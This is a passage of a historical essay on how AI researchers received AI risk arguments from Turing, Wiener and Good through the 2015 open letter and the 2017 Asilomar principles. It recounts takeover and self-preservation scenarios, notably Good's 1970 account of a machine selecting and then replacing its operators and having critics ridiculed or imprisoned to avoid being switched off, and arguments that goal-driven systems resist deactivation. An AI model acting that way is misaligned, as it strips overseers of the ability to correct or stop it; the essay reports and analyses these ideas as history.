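The distinction between being true and being open to judgement does not depend on Mendel's case. Schleiden's theory of the embryo was false, but botanists knew how to test it. Darwin's snapdragons appeared in roughly the proportions that Mendel's law predicts, but neither Darwin nor anyone around him could have recognised the law in them.

But Mendel illustrates the distinction badly. His first readers took his paper for a repetition of what other hybridists had already reported, rather than recoiling from it, so they had no reason to examine the part that was new. The statistician Ronald Fisher, whom both Olby and Brannigan quote, made this point in 1936. He thought the readers of 1900 also found only what they expected. The lecture has no term for cases where experts admit a claim because they mistake it for a more familiar one. The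 paper is published, cited a few times and included in the handbook, but experts examine the new idea no more than if an editor had rejected it.

So the fact that a true claim was long ignored does not show that a discipline's rules kept it out. Brannigan suspects that Mendel's story is popular because people feel the same sense of injustice about it as they do about Galileo's, and advocates of any neglected idea will find it attractive. The way experts responded to the claim is better evidence, especially whether they could say what would count against it and whether anyone went to look. Mendel and Nägeli did look, but in the wrong plant. On that evidence, Mendel was a hybridist in good standing and was outside the true only with regard to the object that later biologists valued most, the trait he had tracked through his counts.

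## How were AI risk arguments treated before 2014?

Norbert Wiener made his case about the danger of AI in *Science*, one of the most widely read scientific journals, and a leading computer scientist replied there within five months. Supporters of AI risk arguments can tell a story much like the old one about Mendel, in which the mathematician Alan Turing was already expecting machines to take control in 1951, Wiener and I. J. Good explained the danger in the 1960s, and AI researchers ignored all three for half a century. This story is partly true, but the reply in *Science* contradicts the claim that researchers ignored Wiener.

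Foucault's scheme helps separate several things that may have happened to AI risk arguments. People might have forbidden the subject or dismissed the speakers as unreasonable. The field might have lacked the objects and methods it needed to judge the arguments. Or experts might have heard them as ordinary arguments, answered them and rejected them, which is not exclusion. The record before 2014 contains some evidence of each except a ban on the subject.

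### A popular subject

Turing called his view heretical, but he presented it on the radio. He gave the talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951) on *The '51 Society*, a BBC discussion programme from Manchester whose regular panel included the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Michael Polanyi. The heresy was mainly that machines could think. As a consequence, Turing expected machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long and at some stage to take control.

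By the 1960s the fear of uncontrollable machines was commonplace. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, reports that when garage doors in Pomona, California, flew open during nearby missile tests, residents wondered whether opening the doors might launch the missiles. In the film *Colossus* (1970), an American computer takes over the world. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, discussed the fear for *Fortune*'s business readers. Wiener told U.S. News & World Report, in the interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, that there was "definitely" a danger of computers getting the upper hand if people did not take a realistic attitude. MIT Press published his last book on the subject, *God & Golem, Inc.*, which won a posthumous National Book Award, according to The Marginalian (2019).

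Most of this fear concerned dangers other than the one the AI risk argument describes. Hong describes how American manufacturers went from seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 to 7,500 ten years later, and critics worried that workers would lose their jobs or become parts of the machinery. Others feared that a small fault would start a nuclear war. In the novel *Fail-Safe* (1962), a burnt-out condenser leads to the bombing of Moscow. None of these dangers requires a capable system pursuing a badly chosen goal. Readers who knew such stories could easily mistake the AI risk argument for another of them, as botanists in the 1870s took Mendel for another hybridist.

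Good, a British mathematician and statistician, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever, in a paper usually dated to 1965 (Good, 1966). Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, a process Good called an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He found it curious that people made this point "so seldom outside of science fiction", and added that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously.

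Good's remark, often quoted as evidence of neglect, is only limited evidence of it. He made it in volume 6 of *Advances in Computers*, a technical series that reached specialists, and Wiener had discussed the control of intelligent machines in *Science* a few years before. Good could fairly say only that people rarely argued that machines designing machines would lead to an intelligence explosion. That argument later spread partly through fiction writers. Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science fiction novelist, quoted Good's passage at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

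### Wiener's argument and Samuel's reply

Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued against the assumption that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. Many people inferred from this assumption that they could always intervene and change what a machine was doing.

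Wiener's counter-example was an IBM program that played checkers (draughts). A simple program of this kind scores each possible move using fixed weights for factors such as the number of pieces and their mobility, then plays the highest-scoring move. A learning program also stops now and then to review past games and work out which weights would have best fitted the wins. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, the IBM program could beat its programmer. It had found its own weights for the factors the programmer chose, and its tactics could be quite unforeseen.

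Wiener accepted that people could in principle understand any machine they built, but he worried that they would understand it too late. People control things by feedback, so they need information while they can still act on it. A driver who reacts too slowly, for example, will hit a wall before he can stop. Similarly, an off switch is little help to an operator who doesn't know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator of a very fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he doesn't sense the position of his limbs.

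Wiener then discussed the goals given to machines. If an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, unsaleable bottles may bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped it. A machine would have to learn nuclear war from war games, because gaining enough experience from real wars would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the nation's survival. Wiener likened this to old tales in which magic grants a wish too literally. He concluded that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

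Arthur Samuel, the IBM computer scientist who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces the central passage. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie, has no will and does not work by magic. He held that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by rules the programmer specified. He argued that anyone who believed otherwise must either believe in magic or think the human will is an illusion.

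The field treated Wiener's claim as admissible. Samuel, who knew the evidence better than anyone, took it seriously enough to publish a reasoned rebuttal. If most readers sided with Samuel, Wiener lost the argument without being excluded from the debate.

It is less clear whether Samuel deserved to win. His passage is a good answer to people who imagine that machines will acquire desires of their own, but Wiener's bottle factory has no desires. It does exactly what its owner specified, and he specified the wrong thing. Samuel's subsidiary intentions make this problem worse, because a program that derives new aims from a faulty instruction will derive faulty ones. The two men agreed about what the checkers program did but disagreed about whether to call it original, and more games of checkers could not have settled that disagreement.

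Twenty years later Samuel judged Wiener more harshly. In drafts for P. R. Masani, the mathematician who edited Wiener's collected works, Samuel (1981) praised a 1952 paper as level-headed and contrasted it with the article in *Science*, in which he thought Wiener showed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". Samuel was judging Wiener's state of mind, which falls under Foucault's division between reason and madness. But he also had an ordinary reason for his view. He thought computers had done a great deal of good and Wiener's fears had turned out largely unjustified.

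Samuel also conceded in the drafts that Wiener had underestimated computers. He thought they were about to enter many domains that Wiener had reserved for the brain, and that Wiener would have been even more afraid had he foreseen this. Samuel wrote these working drafts long after the exchange, so they show what one opponent had come to think, not how computer scientists received Wiener in 1960. Such language also appeared in disputes that were not about computers. Hong describes a quarrel over nuclear strategy in the same years, in which the strategist Herman Kahn dismissed the anti-nuclear scientists' opinions as "nonsense" and a "layman's view", while campaigners called any discussion of using the bombs insane.

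### Did Turing, Wiener and Good pose the alignment problem?

Later readers have found much in these writings that looks familiar. People discussed AI risk on the online forum Less Wrong long before most universities did. One post there, *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, remarks on the "strong overlap" between Wiener and the forum's themes, and quotes his passages on the war game and the sorcerer's apprentice. His pages on the theory of games and on the slow time scale of science are harder to match with those themes, and readers who select passages in this way can make almost anyone look like a forerunner.

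Canguilhem's test requires more than finding similar passages. In the passage that later writers quote, Turing wanted to know whether machines could think, and he predicted that they would take over if they could. The later alignment researchers shared his forecast that people would lose control, but they asked what aims to give the machines and how to do so, which Turing did not ask in that passage.

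Wiener came much closer to later AI risk arguments. His warning about the purpose people put into a machine describes the problem of specifying a goal, and he worried, as later researchers do, that a capable machine may carry out a faulty instruction before anyone can stop it. He also saw a conflict between intelligence and obedience. He used the example of slaveholders, who wanted slaves to be both clever enough to help and completely subservient, which he thought was impossible.

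But Wiener's guiding concept was feedback, and he thought most of the danger came from the difference in speed between people and machines. In his examples, people fail to intervene because they are slow or ignorant. He did not argue that a machine would stop them from intervening because doing so served its goal, though he came nearest to this with the clever slave who manages his master. He also did not propose a way to instil the right purpose, beyond saying that understanding must keep pace with performance. On Canguilhem's test, he posed one part of the alignment problem within a different science.

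Good stated more of the risk argument, though not mainly in the paper that people cite. That paper opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. According to a Gizmodo article, discussions of artificial intelligence rarely omit the paper's passage about ever better machines. The opening line changes how that passage reads, because Good was recommending that the machine be built, and its docility was a condition of its usefulness.

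Good's other writings are more explicit. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) collects them in a timeline of early ideas on AI catastrophe; lukeprog is the pen name of Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran an institute devoted to the problem. Good stated the alignment problem in 1959, when he wrote that an explosion of machine design might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was "to give them the aim of serving human beings".

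In 1970 Good explained why people could not rely on cutting off the power. The machine could recommend who should operate it, suggest paying them well, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. It could then replace them with robots. It could have its critics ridiculed, and later imprisoned if necessary. Good concluded that people must watch the machine's motivation, as they do with politicians. He proposed founding an association to consider the matter and hoped for a thorough discussion of the safeguards by 1980.

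Good therefore asked the later researchers' question and gave some of their reasons, but he did not share all their concerns. In the same 1970 text he assigned zero utility to a world of unconscious machines in which people were extinct, and he preferred it to societies in which most people had lived in misery. Few alignment researchers would describe their aim in a way that allowed for this preference. He also had no method. In 1982 he suggested that people might first build an ultraintelligent machine and then ask it to solve the philosophical problems of ethics, which later researchers would regard as assuming that the hard part was done.

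The timeline shows how later ideas turn earlier works into precursors. lukeprog lists a 1947 novelette under "perverse instantiation", a term from a book that Nick Bostrom had not yet published, and finds a "treacherous turn" in a 1977 novel. He wrote that the ideas "grew and mutated" over decades as they passed between many minds, and he told a critic that knowing this might reduce hero worship. He also said he had hoped to find a good idea he had not met elsewhere, but had not found one. The old literature may have held nothing more, or he may have found only what he already expected, as Fisher said readers of Mendel's paper did in 1900.

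### The presidential panel of 2008–09

The clearest evidence of how leading AI researchers regarded these arguments before 2014 comes from a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main American scientific society. Its president set up the panel in 2008, with members including Margaret Boden, Tom Dietterich, Oren Etzioni and Barbara Grosz. AAAI asked them to examine the "myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures". After months of discussion by email and phone, they met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the risks of recombinant DNA in 1975.

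In August 2009 the panel's chairs, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell, reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The members who worked on this subject wanted to tell the public that such outcomes were unlikely, explain why scientists felt comfortable, and turn attention back to shorter-term challenges. The panel's other two groups dealt with those challenges, including privacy, criminal uses of AI, and legal liability when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake.

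The panel reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, whereas Foucault's monsters receive no such review. But Horvitz and Selman's summary gives hardly any argument for its conclusion. The closest thing to a reason is their contrast with 1975, when biologists had just learned to modify genetic material and needed to act urgently. AI had progressed gradually, and its researchers found the pace somewhat disappointing. This better supports the view that the danger was distant than the view that people would keep control if highly capable machines arrived.

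The chairs also attributed the concern to lay people, futurists, science fiction authors and popular films. The two writers they named in this connection were Ray Kurzweil, a futurist who expected a technological utopia, and Isaac Asimov, the author of the fictional laws of robotics. They used Good's phrase "intelligence explosion" without his name, and mentioned neither Turing, a founder of computer science who had predicted the loss of control, nor Wiener, who had published the warning in *Science*. This choice of names made the argument look like an outsider's. No rule of the field required it, and in a summary of a few pages it may just reflect what the panel thought the public was reading.

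The panel's proposals for research best fit Foucault's conditions for a discipline. Some members wanted more work to define "intelligence explosion" and its different classes, and they expected technical work to show how likely each class was. The panel also thought research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. Although the panel rejected the conclusion, it partly admitted the question, because its members treated the claim as not yet precise enough for the field to judge and named some of the work that might make it so.

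Selman adds to this explanation in *Intelligence Explosion*, slides that look back on the panel about five years later. He recalls that AI researchers had developed planning, reasoning and learning techniques on the assumption that someone would "somehow" provide the perceptual input. Robots could not really see or hear. Arguments about machines that pursue goals in the world therefore concerned something that no laboratory had. Whereas botanists in the 1860s had peas to count, an AI researcher in 2009 could not test whether a capable system would resist correction, because no existing system was capable enough.

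### Outside the universities, and inside them

Much of the writing that later became influential appeared outside academic channels. Eliezer Yudkowsky worked at an independent institute, first called the Singularity Institute and now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute published a book of his debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI might advance (Hanson and Yudkowsky). According to lukeprog, many of the ideas had taken shape earlier, from 1991, on the mailing list of the extropians, a group of technological optimists. He wrote that subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private, though he later thought he had the dates wrong.

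Starting a separate institute is not in itself evidence of exclusion, because the founders may have been turned away elsewhere or may never have applied. The extropians' mailing list also had some features of what Foucault called societies of discourse. A computer scientist in 2005 would have had to search for the arguments before refuting them. Rejection letters from journals and failed grant applications would show who excluded whom, but the published recollections do not rely on any.

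Academic publishers were open to the subject. In 2008 Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, with two chapters by Yudkowsky, one of them on AI. The 2009–10 edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, used by generations of AI students, discussed Good, Yudkowsky and Stephen Omohundro, who had argued that most goal-driven systems would try to protect themselves. In 2012 Springer published the academic collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, which reprinted the panel's report as *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman 2012). A commentary printed with the report argued that "no one need cry in the wilderness", since more and more people would take part over time.

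The philosopher David Chalmers complained in 2010 that academics had neglected the intelligence explosion. His article then received academic replies, including one in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* by Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale. Muehlhauser (2012) answered McDermott. Their exchange was a normal academic dispute, in which each side could say which premise it rejected. Part of it concerned computational complexity, the theory of how much work different problems demand of any computer. Muehlhauser accepted McDermott's view of the theory's main open question but denied that it counted against an intelligence explosion. He argued that a program would only have to improve itself until it vastly outperformed people, not solve every hard problem quickly.

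However, it took place in a philosophy journal. A student could read about AI risk in a textbook and a philosopher could publish on it, but an AI researcher had few examples of technical work to follow. Before 2014, the arguments were admissible in some parts of the university but had little standing in the departments where people built AI systems.

### How far to trust the recollections

Most accounts of dismissal come from people who sympathised with the arguments, and most were written after the arguments had gained ground. Someone who was laughed at in 2008 and invited to speak in 2018 has a reason to remember the laughter, while the people who laughed have little reason to write about it. Histories of the subject also rarely include people who raised it once, met with indifference and moved to another field.

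Selman is a useful witness because he co-chaired the sceptical panel. He recalls that warnings of risk "came from outside AI", and that researchers thought them too alarmist and perhaps over-hyped. His account confirms that the supporters did not invent the dismissive attitude, but it is less reliable on where the warnings came from. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that intelligent machines threaten our existence, although he thought people had little choice but to build them. Good and Turing also knew computing well. Selman is probably remembering the warnings of 2008, when the best-known voices were futurists.

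Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, give a more careful account of why researchers had written so little technical work on the subject. Both work on AI safety and want more such research, so they are not neutral, but only one of their four reasons is about prejudice: the idea first became popular as a science fiction trope, and sensational media reports deterred some academics. The other three concern the work itself. Human survival involves so many present and future people that a single researcher can hardly pursue it as an objective. Computer scientists had no habit of writing about the possible harms of any new technology. Most research relevant to survival also bears on smaller problems of safety and ethics, so researchers were likely to explain it in terms of those more concrete applications.

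If Critch and Krueger are right, a history that counts only papers on extinction will exaggerate the exclusion. A researcher who verified that a program stayed within its limits was doing work that mattered for AI risk, whatever the paper's introduction said. Researchers were also silent about harms of every kind, including unemployment and loss of privacy, so their silence cannot have been a rule against the extinction argument in particular.

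The sources written at the time are more trustworthy than the recollections. They suggest that experts responded when presented with the argument but did not build on one another's responses, which the recollections tend to miss. Samuel answered Wiener in 1960, the panel reviewed the intelligence explosion in 2009, and McDermott answered Chalmers in 2012. But Horvitz and Selman did not mention Samuel's objection, although it would have supported their scepticism, and they proposed defining an intelligence explosion 44 years after Good had defined it. Researchers who treat a claim as part of their discipline keep track of the objections and try to settle them, whereas AI researchers before 2014 mostly considered the argument and then returned to other work.

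## Who spoke for the arguments between 2014 and 2017, and who answered?

Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman chaired the AAAI panel of 2008–09 and reported that its members doubted people would lose control of AI on a large scale. In January 2015 both signed an open letter on making AI "robust and beneficial", alongside Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Elon Musk. Three members of their panel, Margaret Boden, Tom Dietterich and Oren Etzioni, also signed it. The letter contains nothing about losing control, so the panel members could sign it without changing their minds.

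The people who spoke about AI risk in these years had very different qualifications and spoke in very different venues. In Foucault's terms, each venue has its own ritual, which sets the requirements for speakers. For example, a newspaper editor will accept a Nobel Prize in physics as a qualification, but the reviewers of a machine learning paper will not.

### An article, a book and some famous warnings

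In May 2014 four scientists asked readers of The Independent, a British newspaper, to take AI more seriously. Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek were physicists. Only Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, worked on AI. *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* opened with a Hollywood film then in cinemas and warned that it would be a mistake to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction.

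They argued that no physical law prevents matter from computing better than a brain does. Machines of superhuman intelligence could keep improving their own design, as Good had realised, and might then manipulate leaders and develop weapons that people could not understand. In the short term the effect of AI would depend on who controlled it, and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all". They complained that hardly anyone did serious research on this outside four non-profit institutes. According to Moss (2014), Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on the advisory board of one of these, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. Tegmark had also co-founded another, the Future of Life Institute. The newspaper listed the contributors' university posts but not these connections.

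Physicists can say with authority whether a law of nature rules out such machines, but only Russell had professional standing on whether people could control them, which is a question about how software pursues goals. The headline nevertheless named only Hawking. In newspapers, at least, a famous scientist's name still makes a statement more credible.

Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence* later in 2014. Bostrom was a professor of philosophy at Oxford and directed its Future of Humanity Institute. His professorship and his publisher qualified him to speak as a scholar, though not as an AI researcher. Policy scholars took up the book quickly. Brundage (2015) reviewed it in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, which the journal *Futures* received in September 2014 and accepted the following July.

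Musk and Hawking made blunter statements. Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover* quotes Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, calling AI "the biggest existential threat" to humanity. Fudzilla's *Gates, Hawking, Musk are Luddites of 2016* (2015) reported Hawking's warning that thinking machines could "spell the end of the human race". Neither man was an AI researcher, and neither remark gave AI researchers anything to test, but some academics answered anyway. J. Mark Bishop, of Goldsmiths in London, pointed out that the roboticist Kevin Warwick had made a very similar prediction in 1997. Repeated premature forecasts are a reason to distrust the dates, but they give little reason to think that a capable system with a faulty goal would be easy to stop.

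Celebrity attention did not amount to admission to a discipline, and neither had the popular fear of machines in the 1960s. A researcher could read about Hawking's fears without changing their own work.

### The Puerto Rico meeting

From 2 to 5 January 2015, leading AI researchers met in San Juan. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists scientific organisers including Horvitz, Selman and Russell, Google's director of research Peter Norvig, and the three founders of DeepMind, Google's AI company. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, helped pay for the conference.

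The organisers approached the subject gradually, giving most of the first day to overviews and AI's effect on the economy. On the second morning, speakers discussed how and when anyone might build human-level AI, and the organisers asked them in the programme to leave the question of machines' goals until four o'clock. The afternoon session was titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?". Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke, and the panel included Yudkowsky and DeepMind's Shane Legg. Selman, who had co-written the sceptical report of 2009, was now appearing alongside people who had made the argument in detail.

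In Foucault's scheme, the conference was a society of discourse. The organisers admitted no journalists and promised not to share anyone's statements without permission. According to a Less Wrong post, *Slides online from "The Future of AI"*, they did not make the conference public until it was over. They said they wanted candid discussion, and they later released slides, so they were probably protecting their guests from headlines about killer robots. The rule against sharing statements also means that outsiders cannot tell who persuaded whom. The post treats the famous names on the guest list as a sign that AI risk was "going mainstream", but some of those guests may have come to disagree.

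### What the letter left out

The institute released its open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), on 11 January. The signatories note that AI has made remarkable progress and that even small improvements are now worth large sums of money. They hope that it might help to eradicate disease and poverty. They recommend research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, explaining that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

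The letter does not mention extinction, superintelligence or loss of control, and gives no dates or probabilities. It refers to dangers only as "potential pitfalls", a phrase that could cover anything from an unfair loan decision to human extinction. It describes a broad consensus that AI research is progressing steadily and that its effect on society will probably grow. The closest it comes to AI risk is a reference to the AAAI panel.

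Such a text can be signed both by people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone and by people who find that idea absurd but want self-driving cars to be safe. Yudkowsky signed, and so did Etzioni, who complained of "fearmongering" the following year. The early signatories also included Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the best-known researchers in deep learning, the method behind much of the recent progress. All three played down the danger at the time.

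The attached research agenda, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), goes further. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark drafted it with advice from many others, including Horvitz, Selman and Dietterich. They sort the computer science into verification, validity, security and control, and use these headings for both the short term and the long term. Under short-term validity, they describe a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which keeps emptying its container and cleaning up the same dirt. Under long-term control, they argue, citing Bostrom, that a system choosing the best actions for its task would avoid deactivation.

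They argue that few people could confidently call the chance of such systems negligible, though they do not predict that the systems will arrive. They recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933. They add that a non-negligible chance is enough to justify a modest investment, as it is with home insurance. Their starkest passage quotes Horvitz's 2014 plan for a long-running study at Stanford, about superintelligences that "would threaten humanity". Horvitz then asked whether such an outcome was possible.

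Many signatories may have read the letter as a call for better software engineering, much as Mendel's first readers missed what was new in his paper. But Russell, Dewey and Tegmark put the unfamiliar claims under a separate heading, where anyone who disagreed could find them and object.

The signatures are poor evidence of what people believed about AI risk. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) had over 70 at first and nearly 7,000 by the time AAAI's *AI Magazine* printed it, but the signatories by then included students, film-makers and futurists. The first signatories' positions are more informative. Dietterich was president of AAAI, and Francesca Rossi was president of the main international AI conference. The letter satisfied the field's ritual for a public statement because it had such signatories and appeared in the society's own magazine, but the editors printed it as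 a letter rather than a research article.

Readers outside the field added what the drafters had left out of the letter. In the subheading of *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly*, CIO described the letter as being about AI "developing beyond human control".

### Musk's grants

Musk did something similar. On 15 January CSER (2015) announced that he had given $10 million for research, most of it technical. In *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, Kumar (2015) quotes him explaining that leading AI researchers were "saying that AI safety is important" and that he agreed with them. Musk was worried about human extinction, but the letter's wording let him count people who did not share that worry as being on his side.

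The Future of Life Institute then asked for proposals. According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that later added its own money, the institute first planned to allocate $6 million. Nearly 300 applicants applied, and on 1 July 2015 the institute chose 37 teams to share about $7 million. Dietterich won a grant to study how a learning system can detect that it is in a situation it can't handle. Rossi also won a grant, and Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon, a past president of AAAI, won one for work on systems that explain their decisions. Benja Fallenstein, of Yudkowsky's institute, won one for work on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values.

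Funding varied widely. *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (University of Oxford, 2015) states that the risk institutes at the two universities received £1 million. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) reported a grant of $49,310, which, together with a smaller grant, would pay for a part-time researcher.

Applying for grants is a ritual that AI researchers know well, and here they performed it for a programme that openly included superintelligence. This is better evidence of admission than anything Hawking said. It is harder to say what they were admitting. Among the projects that Kumar singles out, only Fallenstein's mentions superintelligence, and a team that works on explaining decisions need have no opinion about extinction. The money also came from outside the field, from a donor whose views everyone knew. (Later philanthropic funding raises the same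 difficulty on a larger scale.)

The organisers had meanwhile lost control of the press coverage. Engadget's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI from going full Skynet* referred to the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. The institute announced the grants in the week that a new *Terminator* film opened, and Tegmark said then that the trouble with the *Terminator* scenario was that it distracted people from the real issues.

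### A philosopher and a computer scientist

Bostrom and Russell made similar claims about capable systems with faulty goals, so comparing their reception gives a rough idea of how much the speaker mattered. Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, wrote in MIT Technology Review (2016) that Bostrom's book consisted of over 300 pages of "philosophical arguments, fables, and metaphors", with little data on when human-level AI would arrive, and he offered his own survey. This is a fair complaint about dates, but the claim that a system with a goal will tend to resist deactivation is an inference, which philosophers are as well trained as anyone to check. Calling the argument philosophical excludes it from the discipline without identifying a mistake in it.

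Critics could not use that response against Russell. He had begun speaking on the subject in 2013, before Bostrom's book appeared, and by September 2016 he was leading a new centre on AI that is compatible with human interests. As a member of the field, he could also defend Bostrom. In MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, he and Allan Dafoe replied to Etzioni that nuclear engineers who study meltdowns are not ignoring the benefits of cheap electricity. But Russell's expertise in AI did not make him an expert in deep learning, then the fastest-advancing part of the field, and some deep learning researchers discounted him as belonging to an older school.

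The comparison is an imperfect test because Bostrom had written a long book about possible futures, while Russell attached his claims to a list of technical problems. AI researchers may have been responding to the form of the work rather than to the person. Bostrom also had some recognition in the field, since Russell, Dewey and Tegmark cite his book several times and the Puerto Rico organisers gave him a main speaking slot. But unlike Russell, he lacked the standing to tell AI researchers how their own systems would behave.

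### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before he became chief scientist of Baidu, the Chinese search company. In a February 2015 interview in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said it might be a terrible problem in hundreds of years, but nobody could do anything productive about it yet. He repeated the comparison in March 2016, when Fortune (2016) quoted him saying he had no objection to a committee on the subject, "but I don't want to be on it".

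Part of this is a forecast, and Ng gave evidence for it. Translation systems had processed far more parallel English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that people learn very differently and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. This is a real argument against the first step of the AI risk argument, at least in the near term, and later progress could confirm or refute it.

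Ng's remark about productive work, by contrast, sets a priority without refuting anything. It resembles Foucault's condition that a statement must fit the range of problems that make sense within current theory. Ng also argued against something that careful supporters had not claimed. He saw no path by which software would "turn evil" and no sign of sentience, but a system with a badly specified goal could cause harm without either. He had already worked on a relevant problem. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark recommend studying how a system can infer what people want from what they do, and among the papers they cite on this is a 2000 paper by Ng and Russell.

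Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, quote a reply to the Mars comparison: people are already spending heavily on more capable AI, so a better analogy would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there. The reply addresses the analogy but not Ng's forecast.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also quote a more difficult objection, which the computer scientist Michael Littman made in 2015. He thought it fine to raise awareness, but compared designing specific safeguards for an unknown kind of AI to engineering airbags before anyone has thought of cars. They answer that researchers have published a good deal of safety work, though they are hardly neutral, since they classify sceptics by the type of mistake each makes. Their answer doesn't address Littman's objection, because researchers could also publish a good deal of work on safeguards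 for the wrong kind of AI. Only experiments on systems resembling the dangerous ones could settle the question, and in 2015 nobody had such systems.

### The Luddite award

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, gave an annual award for the worst anti-technology idea. Its ten nominees in December 2015 included campaigners against autonomous weapons, states that limited licence-plate readers, and "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse (ITIF, 2015). The "alarmists" won with 27 per cent of a public vote. ITIF (2016) described them as a loose coalition of scientists and luminaries, and named Musk and Hawking.

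ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, justified the award by the effects of the warnings. He argued that doomsday scenarios frighten policymakers and the public, which erodes support for research that would raise productivity and wages. He conceded that neither Musk nor Hawking was personally a Luddite, and that Musk paid for AI research, including research on safety. His reasons did not address whether the warnings were true, including whether a capable system would resist correction.

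Of the responses in this period, the award came closest to Foucault's prohibition, because Atkinson complained that saying such things did harm. However, ITIF had no power to forbid anything and did not speak for AI researchers. Some people in computing and journalism objected. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards*, on a blog of the main American computing society, called the awards "dumb", and a Gizmodo journalist who thought most of the nominations made sense was perturbed to find AI on the list.

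### The Stanford report

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which Horvitz had planned at Stanford, produced its first report in September 2016. In *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, Stone, Brooks and colleagues (2016) mainly considered how AI might change city life, from transport to health care. They wrote in the summary that they had found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". Their reason was that nobody had developed machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent", or was likely to in the near future.

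This does address a claim. It denies that any systems will pursue goals in the next few years, and the second step of the AI risk argument is that some will. But the conclusion covers only imminent threats, whereas Horvitz's 2014 plan had asked whether people could "one day" lose control, and Hawking, Russell and their co-authors had written about a period of decades.

Will Knight collected reactions to the report for MIT Technology Review in *Artificial intelligence wants to be your bro, not your foe*. Russell agreed that there was no imminent threat but rejected what he saw as the implication that there was no long-term risk. Tegmark said some AI researchers thought the report too pessimistic about superhuman machines. These were ordinary disagreements about a forecast. Etzioni, one of the report's authors, told Knight that the fearmongering was "not based on any data" and that "extremists"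 would ignore the report. Ronald Arkin, who studies autonomous weapons at Georgia Tech, was glad of a rest from the "so-called experts of doom". Etzioni and Arkin were describing the people who made the arguments, as people do when they treat a claim as doctrine.

Etzioni, Erik Brynjolfsson, Ryan Calo, Kevin Leyton-Brown and David Parkes, five of the report's seventeen authors, had been among the early signatories of the 2015 letter. The letter had committed them to research on robust and beneficial AI, which they could consistently support while seeing no danger to humanity in the foreseeable future.

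### The Asilomar principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a second conference at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met in 2009. CSER (2017) called it a sequel to the Puerto Rico conference. The speakers again included people from outside AI, such as the cosmologist Martin Rees and the philosopher Huw Price. The meeting produced the Asilomar AI Principles, which are more explicit about risk than the 2015 letter. They mention catastrophic and existential risks and call for efforts to reduce them in proportion to their expected impact. Many AI researchers signed the principles.

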